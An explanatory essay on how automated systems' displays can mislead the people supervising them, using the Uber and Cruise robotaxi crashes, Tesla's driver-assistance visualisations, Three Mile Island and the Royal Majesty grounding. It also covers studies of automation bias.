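Changing labels on a preview might not have warned the Tempe operator. They are a useful warning only if the labels of harmless objects rarely change. The NTSB does not report how often labels changed on ordinary trips, but Uber's concern about false alarms suggests that the system was often unsure what it was detecting. An operator who had seen the labels change on hundreds of parked cars and bushes would have learned to ignore the changes. A display designer might also have steadied the labels to make the picture calmer, or left out unidentified objects, and either choice would have weakened the warning. Meanwhile, the planned path,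 which most people would check first, would have stayed clear.

An operator studying the screen is also not looking at the road, where the woman was plainly visible without a display to interpret. At best, the flicker would have made the operator look up. The flicker would be much more useful to an engineer replaying a recording, who could notice that the software kept losing its history of an object and fix the fault before a similar situation arose.

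### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

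The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test pedestrian recognition, the step that had failed in Uber's software. Volvo's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a more convincing physical test. It drove a standard XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, in conditions that matched the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

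If Volvo's warning had been active and had worked as simulated, it would have sounded at the moment the preview showed a cyclist riding along the next lane. This conflict would have given the operator a good reason to look at the road. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to prioritise the brake commands, so both systems could run at once.

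### San Francisco, October 2023

The San Francisco crash, on 2 October 2023, involved an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A Nissan with a human driver struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped briefly, then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned: a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has large redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two into a single timeline and recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. The basic sequence of events is not in dispute.

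Before either collision, the software was tracking the woman and the Nissan correctly. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own, and did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, a preview with both predicted paths could have shown them meeting. As with the sliding box in Tempe, a person could have inferred something from the model that the software did not.

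In San Francisco, a Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car's software began to lose track of her within a second of the first impact, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car braked because it detected something in the space ahead, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it struck her.

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian, just as she landed in its lane. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman takes the same calculation to mean that a computer reacting immediately could have stopped in time. He adds that the car could have tracked her up to the first collision, and argues that the software should not drop a nearby pedestrian from its model of the scene when she has just been hit.

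### How the software misread the collision

The car's next action depended on where its software located the impact. The woman was low on the ground and so close to the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar units used for collision detection. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software had no accurate position for her and recorded a collision with the side of the car, although the car had struck her head-on.

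The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but for a side collision it chose the less drastic response of pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

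A preview of that manoeuvre would have looked routine. It would have shown a collision at the side of the car, nobody underneath, and a short path to a stopping place safely out of traffic. The preview would have shown the model accurately, and the manoeuvre would have looked considerate towards other road users.

This was mostly a failure of detection. One of the car's wide-angle cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car came to rest. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so it had no lasting object to draw. There was also a sensing failure, because the lidar had a blind area, and the software misclassified the collision. After the impact, labeling her correctly would not have helped while the software had her position wrong. According to Exponent, her label made no difference because the system responded to a collision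 with a pedestrian the same way as to one with any other object that was not a vehicle.

Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one of the rear wheels turn out of step with the others. The software treated this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. In effect, the only sign of her in the model was a wheel fault, so a display of the car's condition would have given a remote operator no reason to think of a person.

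### What the remote staff could see

No reviewer could have rejected this plan in time, because the car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds of the collision, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

It is less clear what the remote team understood. Notes from Cruise's own early interviews record that one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. That may go too far, since someone can see a car pull over without realising a person is beneath it. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly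 what the team saw. At the least, the video and sound contained evidence of a serious collision with a person the car's world model had lost track of.

Cruise employees began to learn of the dragging about six hours later. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer looked at data from the remote assistance centre and found that the car had moved forward one or two car lengths after the impact. He already knew that it had hit a woman, and he worked out that she had probably been underneath it while it moved. The record of the car's movement did not show this by itself. He could work it out only because he had time to combine the record with what he had learned elsewhere.

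A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar failure, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and states that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. Koopman proposes a broader rule that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote staff if it cannot. Under that rule, a car that lost track of a pedestrian would stay still, whereas Cruise's software proceeded as if she were no longer there.

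## What driver-assistance screens draw and what they leave out

The Tempe operator had no picture of what her car had detected, but many drivers now have one. A *rendered scene* is an on-screen drawing of the surrounding road, vehicles and people, based on the system's detections. Tesla's is probably the best known. The company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), drives the car on most roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over.

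*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, describes a display that shows the roadway with vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. The display highlights the objects the system is "actively controlling for" and draws blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead.

A simpler Tesla feature asks for the driver's approval. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the screen shows a red line at the junction ahead, and the car stops there, even when the light is green, unless the driver confirms that it should continue. Full Self-Driving doesn't ask for confirmation, even before a lane change, so the driver can only watch and intervene. The manual also warns drivers never to "make assumptions and predict when and where" the car will stop, although one of the main purposes of a preview is to help people predict this.

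### From a detection to a drawn figure

The stock 3D figures on Tesla's screen each stand for a kind of object. Electrek (2019) reported that a Twitter user called green had published images of some of them, including a traffic light, before Tesla showed them to drivers. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide to an earlier version, lists separate figures for bicycles and motorcycles, but the dog figure also represents other animals of about that size, and an orange cone can represent a construction barrel. A driver who sees a cone on the screen can't tell whether the software distinguished between a cone and a barrel.

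Some details of the cars drawn on the screen don't come from the sensors. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.12 will receive more detailed vehicle models* describes an update that added wheels to the drawn cars and would also show open doors. The display can add wheels to every car without detecting any, but the software has to detect an open door to draw it correctly. An open door is the kind of clue that was missing from the object list for the parked van. The driver can't tell from the picture which details the car measured.

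Designers can also correct the picture on the screen without correcting the perception behind it. *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*, from Tesla Oracle, reports that the screen drew the wagons of a freight train as trucks. A Twitter user suggested drawing a railway wagon whenever a large truck-like object is on a railway track. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "fair point". That rule would correct the picture, but the detector might still confuse trains with trucks, and drivers would no longer see the error on the screen.

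Tesla sometimes waits before displaying a new graphic. It added a flat-fronted European truck to its software in October 2025 but activated it only in spring 2026, once data from its cars showed that the software could recognise such trucks with high confidence. Until then, European drivers saw the long-nosed North American version. Tesla took the same approach with horses and golf carts, according to Teslarati's *Tesla begins factoring international designs in Full Self-Driving visualization*. Waiting keeps unreliable graphics off the screen, but the software may recognise horses fairly well for months before the screen can show one.

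Individual detections usually have to pass a probability threshold too. Most displays also need some smoothing over time, because figures that blinked on and off with every uncertain camera frame would be unreadable. Tesla's manual gives no thresholds or timings. For illustration, suppose the cameras take 36 pictures a second and the display waits for ten detections in a row. A pedestrian would then appear on the screen about a quarter of a second late, during which a car at 30 mph travels 11 feet. Smoothing can also keep a figure on the screen briefly after the software has lost the object.

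In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, Musk describes two internal views that Tesla's engineers have used to find faults. One draws boxes and labels over the camera images, so a pedestrian the software missed would still be visible, but without a box. The other is closer to what customers see, a drawing that combines the input from all the sensors and includes no camera images.

The picture shown to customers has become more lifelike over the years. Teslarati's *Tesla plans to use Unreal Engine for driver visualization with crazy upgrade* reported a plan to draw it with video game software. In November 2026, *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* (Anderson, 2026) compared the vehicles drawn by version 15 of Full Self-Driving to those in a video game. *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (DaSilva, 2026) objects that Tesla's new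 display competes with the road for the driver's attention.

### When the picture and the driving come apart

Tesla's manual cautions that the picture on the screen "may not be a holistic representation" of the objects, road markings and signals the system takes into account, and that it may leave out camera data the system uses. The edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for older Model S cars has the same note. According to this note, an object can affect the car's behaviour without appearing on the screen.

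The note doesn't mention objects that the system has missed altogether. That warning is on another page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, which says the system may not always detect pedestrians, cyclists or animals, and may miss objects because of their distance or position or because something blocks a camera. The system can perform much worse in low light, fog or direct sun, and NHTSA has investigated its performance in such conditions. A driver who had read only the note about the picture could reasonably conclude that the car detects everything on the screen and other objects as well.

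The picture can differ from the driving because the car no longer has to list vehicles and road boundaries before choosing an action. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, explained that the car now uses a single end-to-end network, which takes in camera video and a few other inputs, such as the route and the car's speed. He gave two main reasons for the change. Engineers found it very hard to write down what people want from a driver, such as how early to brake, and passing a list of objects from perception to planning lost important information, including how uncertain the measurements were.

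The same network can still output representations of objects and traffic lights, a 3D model of the scene or an explanation in words, if engineers prompt it to. Training it to produce these outputs can help it drive. But Elluswamy calls them all "auxiliary" and says that only the control actions matter in the car.

In a classical system, the planner and the display both work from the same list of objects. In Tesla's design, the network turns the sensor data *O* into internal codes *Z*, and both the action *A* and the objects on a display *D* could come from those codes by separate routes:

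*O* → *Z* → *A*

*O* → *Z* → *D*

The action and the picture may therefore depend on different parts of *Z*. The network may output a pedestrian for the screen to show while its steering and braking commands are unaffected by her, or it may brake for something it never lists as an object.

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) includes examples that a display would struggle to draw. The car waits for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road, and it backs up and drives around some geese that are standing still. Elluswamy attributes this behaviour to subtle cues such as how the birds' legs move, and jokes that a traditional system would need a "chicken leg detector". A stock figure of an animal would not show these cues. He also shows a car moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. If the screen had no figure for puddles, a driver watching it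 would see the car leave a clear lane for no apparent reason.

It's harder to find good evidence of objects that the screen draws and the car ignores. On an owners' forum, Knightshade discusses a Tesla that drew parked cars correctly but planned a path that would have hit one, and suggests that the picture and the planner may have used unrelated networks. But a classical planner can also choose a bad path around a car it has detected correctly. The post also concerns an earlier version of the software.

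Recent versions of Tesla's system can drive without producing a picture, according to Tesla. Elluswamy describes the extra outputs as "probes" that engineers can attach to the network for training, then detach when the car is driving or keep for debugging. He also says that the part that draws the surroundings in 3D belongs to the same network that produces the controls. That should make large disagreements between the drawing and the controls less common than they would be with two unrelated networks, but it doesn't rule them out.

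It is still unclear which outputs feed the driver's screen, how often the picture doesn't match the driving, and whether version 15 changed either, since both talks predate it. The highlighting is also hard to interpret. If the network selects the highlighted objects as another auxiliary output, a highlighted cyclist is the network's prediction of what is influencing the car, and the cyclist may not be what made the car slow down.

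Waymo's design links detected objects more closely to driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a module that splits the scene into dozens of objects and passes them to the part of the system that chooses the car's action. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the module found everything. But a second module, which considers the scene as a whole, also feeds into that decision, so a Waymo could respond to something that is not on its object list. Each object is probably represented by a learned string of numbers that can capture details such as the position of a pedestrian's head and arms, so a simple figure on a screen would leave out much of what the car was using.

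### People and cyclists missing from the screen

In 2017 Heather Knight, a robotics researcher at Stanford University, reviewed Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier and more limited form of driver assistance, after a drive with a colleague. She estimated that it classified about 30 per cent of other cars and 1 per cent of cyclists. But she gave the display an A+ and called it her favourite feature because it "helps the driver understand shortcomings of the car" (Ingram, 2017, *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Is a Danger to Cyclists, Robotics Expert Says*).

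Knight could see the cyclists through the windscreen, so when they didn't appear on the screen, she could tell that the system was missing them. The display was useful to her because she could compare it with the road and was looking for faults. She could not have used it to discover a cyclist that both she and the system had missed.

Her figures are rough estimates from one trip, and some readers complained that she had too little evidence for her conclusions. She pointed out that a car may detect something without being able to classify it. In 2017, a cyclist missing from the screen was still a fairly good sign of a perception problem. The caveat matters more today because, in a car with Tesla's current design, the network might have responded to the cyclist without producing one for the screen.

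A more recent ride in a Model 3 included Arthur Maltin, who works for a public relations firm that represents the Dawn Project, a campaign against Tesla's software. Maltin pointed out two women on the street whom the screen showed as one person. He also described cars that appeared and disappeared, and parked cars that moved around. Tangermann reports in *If You Pay Attention to Tesla’s FSD Map on the Dashboard* that Maltin blamed the car's reliance on cameras without lidar. The Dawn Project has an interest in finding faults, but anyone in the car could have checked his claim about the two women.

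The moving cars are weaker evidence, because the drawing software can produce a similar effect by itself. For years, vehicles on Tesla's screen jittered, jumped and rotated in ways that real vehicles do not. When this stopped in October 2024, Elluswamy explained that Tesla had fixed "a four year old bug in the rendering" (Klender, 2024, *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization*). Drivers who had taken the jumping cars as a sign of poor perception were at least partly wrong. Flicker is therefore a less reliable warning than it seemed in the Tempe example, where the labels were changing inside the world model.

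### What the displays do for passengers

Most experiments on these displays measure how people feel about the car. In one summarised by Colley and colleagues, a miniature drawing of the car's surroundings, much like Tesla's, increased trust. In another, colouring the real scene according to what the car had detected helped people understand the situation but didn't change their trust or mental effort. Colley's group had earlier found that showing the predicted paths of other road users raises mental effort, which suggests that more information is not always better.

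In the group's three-day study, ratings of trust and perceived safety improved when software kept adjusting the graphics to suit each person. The adjustments did not change the car's perception or driving, so a manufacturer can increase people's trust in a car by changing only the graphics.

The simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues instead varied how many errors passengers could notice. Each passenger took three rides of about four minutes. One ride had vague explanations, with terms such as "vehicle" and "road user". The other two had specific explanations, of which either 1 out of 22 or 12 out of 24 were wrong. After each ride, passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

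| Explanations | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt almost exactly as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right, so their feelings of safety followed the errors they could notice. Their wish to take over also rose, but the difference between the two rides with specific explanations was not statistically significant.

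The errors may also have made some people more watchful. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decision. The eye-tracking data offer some support for this, but not enough to rely on. On the ride where half the explanations were wrong, passengers' gaze was, on average, closest to that of a researcher who had watched the lane and the relevant road users, but it also strayed far from the researcher's gaze more often.

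All of these errors were mislabelled objects or traffic lights, such as a pedestrian announced as a cyclist, and none affected how the car drove. Neither this experiment nor the three-day study omitted a road user from the information given to passengers. Passengers can check a wrong label against the street. If the car had failed to detect the pedestrian, it would not have announced her, and passengers would probably have felt as calm as they did with the vague explanations.

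## Instruments that report what the automation believes

Nuclear reactor operators and ships' officers had to rely on displays long before cars had screens showing the road. A car passenger can check the screen by looking through the windscreen, but operators cannot look inside a reactor, and officers on the open sea have few landmarks. In accidents in 1979 and 1995, crews misjudged a dangerous situation for hours because they mistook a display of what the automation had ordered or calculated for a display of what had happened.

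### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The steam generators normally carried heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

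A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators inferred that the valve was shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line. The operators were using the drain line because they thought the system was too full.

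They thought so because of another instrument, which correctly measured the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators used that level to judge how much water the whole system held. But water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the tank. As the level rose, the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the reactor core would not have been damaged if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

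Other readings could have shown the operators their mistake. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor thought the pipe was hot because the valve had opened normally a little earlier, and a small leak usually kept the pipe hot. The system's pressure was falling while the level in the tank rose, a combination the crew had never seen in operation or in training. At 4:11 an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. About an hour into the accident, the main cooling pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators eventually switched them off to protect them.

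Each of these readings had another possible explanation, and the control room displayed them confusingly. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve on the same line, which stopped the leak. It is unclear who suggested closing it. One operator testified that the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

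This crew was not unusually careless. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling because the tank level was rising. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9 per cent power, and no serious damage followed. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what the operators should have done.

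### The *Royal Majesty*'s position

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995. At 10:25 the next evening, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to an antenna cable that came loose from the ship's GPS receiver about 52 minutes after departure.

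Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour on average, so the position on the display never jumped.

The receiver had several ways of signalling the change, but none of them worked:

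- It chirped for one second. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear it.
- It displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position. Both were in very small letters on a small screen, and every watch officer testified that he had not seen them.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
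- It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check that mark, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing.

The data also still carried the identifying code for GPS, because the industry standard's list of receiver modes did not include dead reckoning.

The autopilot had its own safeguard. It continuously made a separate dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now used the same compass and speed sensor, so they were practically identical and the alarm stayed silent. The autopilot also restarted its own estimate from the receiver's position after each successful comparison, so even with separate sensors it might have missed an error that grew so slowly.

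The officers' manual checks had the same weakness. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. When the master compared the chart with the electronic map, the two agreed because both showed the receiver's estimate.

Other sources on the ship did not depend on that estimate:

| Source | What it could have shown | Why it did not help |
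|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, which finds a position from radio stations on land | The ship's true position | The officers regarded it as a backup, and the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time |
| Depth sounder | Unexpectedly shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Its alarm was still at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres |
| Radar | Nantucket Island | The second officer had the only active radar on its 6-mile range, which was too short |
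| Buoys marking the shipping lane | That the ship was not in the lane | The chief officer mistook another buoy for the first one, and the second officer reported seeing the next one when he had not |
| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket, and blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports but took no action |

The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error that was probably well over ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

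The chief officer's mistake about the buoy is easier to understand. He expected the first buoy at a certain time, distance and bearing, and a radar echo appeared there, probably from a buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lane. The echo was a real measurement, but it showed only that an object was at that distance and bearing from the ship. He identified the object from the map, which showed the ship in the wrong place. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye.

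The master repeatedly asked whether his officers had seen the buoys, which was a sensible way to check the ship's position without the GPS. The check failed partly because the second officer relied on the GPS to answer. He told investigators that he reported the second buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The officers had some grounds for confidence because the GPS had been reliable for over three years. When it had failed, the map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded, so they had come to rely on that alarm instead of checking the receiver's own display. The NTSB describes them as "sailing the map display", an example of automation bias. Meanwhile, a printer at the back of the bridge was recording courses of 197 and 0 degrees from the receiver's data, although the ship was steering about 336. Investigators later used this record to work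 out when the cable had come loose.

### Command, estimate and measurement

A display can show three kinds of value that look alike. A *command* is what the automation has ordered, an *estimate* is what it has calculated from other values and assumptions, and a *measurement* is a reading from a sensor that responds to the thing itself. At Three Mile Island, the operators mistook a command for a measurement of the valve's position. On the *Royal Majesty*, an estimate replaced a measurement without any obvious change in the display.

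A measurement can mislead too, if people take it as evidence of something else. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island gave the correct level in the tank, but the operators mistakenly treated it as a gauge of the water in the reactor.

The *Royal Majesty* also shows why a plan and a display based on the same estimate agree with each other. Let *x* be the ship's actual distance from its planned track and *e* the error in its estimated position. The display shows the ship at a distance of

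*x̂* = *x* + *e*

The autopilot steers to keep *x̂* close to zero because *x̂* is the only distance it has. When it succeeds, *x* is close to −*e*, so the ship is off its track by about the full error while the display shows it on course. A better autopilot would only bring the displayed position closer to the track.

The alarm failed for the same reason. It compared one estimate, *x* + *e*, with another that was also *x* + *e*, and the difference was zero whatever the size of *e*. Loran-C had an error of its own, *e*<sub>2</sub>, so comparing it with the GPS position would have given *e* − *e*<sub>2</sub>. Near Nantucket, where Loran-C was accurate, that difference would have been about 17 miles. (How separate two sources have to be for such a comparison to work is a question for the later section on second world models.)

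The same applies to a car's plan preview, where a path that passes neatly between the drawn objects is no evidence that those objects are in the right places.

### When a display draws the laws of the process

Engineers have tried to design displays that make such errors easier to notice. In *ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced for industrial plants, the display shows both the readings and how they should be related. For a water tank, it might draw the inflow, outflow and changing level as one figure that looks balanced only when the three are consistent with conservation of mass.

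*Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) describes two opposing predictions about what happens when a sensor fails. An operator might notice the fault because the figure no longer balances, or might be more easily misled because the figure is so clear that the displayed state is easily mistaken for the real one.

Which of these happens should depend on where the values come from. Suppose water enters and leaves the tank at 10 litres a minute, so the level is steady, and then the inflow sensor sticks at 6. If the outflow has its own sensor, the display shows 6 litres entering, 10 leaving and a steady level. These values are inconsistent, so the operator knows something is wrong, although the cause could be a faulty sensor or an unmeasured supply of water. But if the plant has no outflow sensor, the display has to calculate the outflow from the inflow and the level. It then shows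 6 entering and 6 leaving, which balance even though the one bad reading has made both values wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm had the same problem, because a law can only expose an error if the display has not already used that law to fill in a missing value.

Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested this in a simulated pasteurisation plant. They compared an ecological interface with a conventional diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments, and gave each either ample or barely adequate sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological interface and ample sensors. With barely adequate sensors, their performance fell more on the ecological interface than on the conventional one. They then did slightly worse with the ecological interface, but this difference was not statistically significant.

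*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) reports that showing these relationships appeared to help diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied the values, but that diagnosis suffered when the display derived them from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. Even then, the ecological interface helped people detect a problem and reason about it in general terms, though they were less accurate about what had failed. So the error did not stay completely hidden, perhaps because a plant has many connected parts and a bad value in one place eventually conflicts with a value somewhere else.

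With either display, sensor failures did not noticeably worsen people's control of the plant in steady conditions. Smooth operation is therefore poor evidence that the display is correct. Neither display performed better when results were averaged over diagnosis and control, so the case for ecological displays depends heavily on the reliability of their sensors.

Bijsterbosch tested a possible improvement in a simulator where sixteen people controlled air traffic. Their display drew the combinations of speed and heading that would bring one aircraft too close to another. It calculated these danger zones from the reported positions and speeds, so a wrong report would produce a normal-looking zone in the wrong place. One version also showed links between the zones, the aircraft and the sensor data behind them. People detected sensor failures better with the links, most clearly in complex traffic.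 They also took longer to respond to the automated advice, apparently because they were using the links to check it. That delay seems acceptable for an air traffic controller with a minute to spare, but a driver would rarely have the time.

### Labelling each value with its source and age

The simplest rule is to label every value as a command, an estimate or a measurement. The light at Three Mile Island could have been labelled "close signal sent", with a separate light connected to a sensor on the valve. The NTSB criticised the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver for showing estimated coordinates in the same size and format as satellite ones, and the main console for giving no sign that the coordinates had become estimates. The lane-detection indicators in modern cars are a basic version of such a label.

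The label has to describe how the system obtained each value, not just which device sent it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the source label on the data named only the device, "GPS". The label on an estimate should also name the sensors used to produce it, so that a reviewer can tell when two values that agree have the same origin. Designers would first have to trace which sensors contribute to each estimate. The NTSB concluded that a systematic study of how each part of the bridge system could fail would probably have exposed the system's shortcomings, including the need to compare independent receivers.

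A display should also show each value's age, counted from the last measurement that supports it. Counting from the last calculation would have been useless on the *Royal Majesty*, because the receiver kept calculating new coordinates. A line reading "last satellite fix 33 hours ago" would have been much harder to misunderstand than "DR". The alarm printer at Three Mile Island needed something similar, because the plant had changed a great deal by the time it printed its latest entries.

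However, people can stop noticing labels. "SOL" and "DR" had appeared during every brief GPS fault, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. It recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them, and an automatic comparison between independent receivers, so that safety would not depend on someone reading the labels.

A label that marks a value as estimated or out of date also needs a value to attach to. In the parked-van example, the display has no entry for the child, so it has nothing to label. It could still show how long ago a sensor last had a clear view of the ground behind the van, or that no sensor has seen that ground at all.

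## How people read an empty display

When a car's screen shows an empty lane past the parked van, most reviewers assume the lane is clear. Researchers have tested this habit in laboratories and hospitals, where they know what the display has missed. People with a good automated aid often do better overall than people without one, but much worse on the few problems the aid fails to report.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Approving the path past the van would be an omission error if the passenger could have seen the child's feet under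 the van.

Professionals make these mistakes too. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### When it is reasonable to trust silence

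Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two separate parts. *Compliance* means acting when the system gives an alert, and *reliance* means taking no precautions when it is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when the system is silent.

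Silence doesn't have to be perfect evidence for reliance to make sense, because checking has a cost. Let *r* be the risk behind an empty display, *d* the chance that a check would find the hazard in time, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *k* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*rdL* > *k*

Suppose a check takes effort worth 1 unit, finds 80 per cent of hazards, and could prevent a loss of 1,000 units. In good light, where the risk calculated earlier was 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is 0.08 units, so the check isn't worth making. In glare, where the risk was 1 in 200, the expected benefit is 4 units, so the check is worth making even though the screen looks the same. For a driver who is already facing the road, the effort of checking, *k*, is close to zero, so it is rarely reasonable to skip the check.

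People don't set their reliance this way. Wiczorek and colleagues had students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90 per cent of the time, while the red cue was right 95 per cent of the time in one group and 75 per cent in the other. The red cue's accuracy should not have affected how far the students trusted green. But the group with the better red cue relied on green, and the other group did not rely on it at all because false alarms had spoiled their trust in it. The students also scored lower than they would have by simply following the cues, so people can rely on an aid too little as well as too much.

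If passengers behave the same way, a car screen that shows few phantom objects will make them more relaxed about empty lanes, even if the car misses as many pedestrians as before. Raising the detection threshold to remove phantoms would make this worse, because the car would miss more pedestrians while its display looked more trustworthy.

### An aid that was silent six times in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each.

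Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It prompted them for 94 of the 100 events, though six of those prompts were wrong. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41 per cent. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3 per cent. The events were easy to notice for anyone watching the gauges and the map. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them 3.92 times out of six on average.

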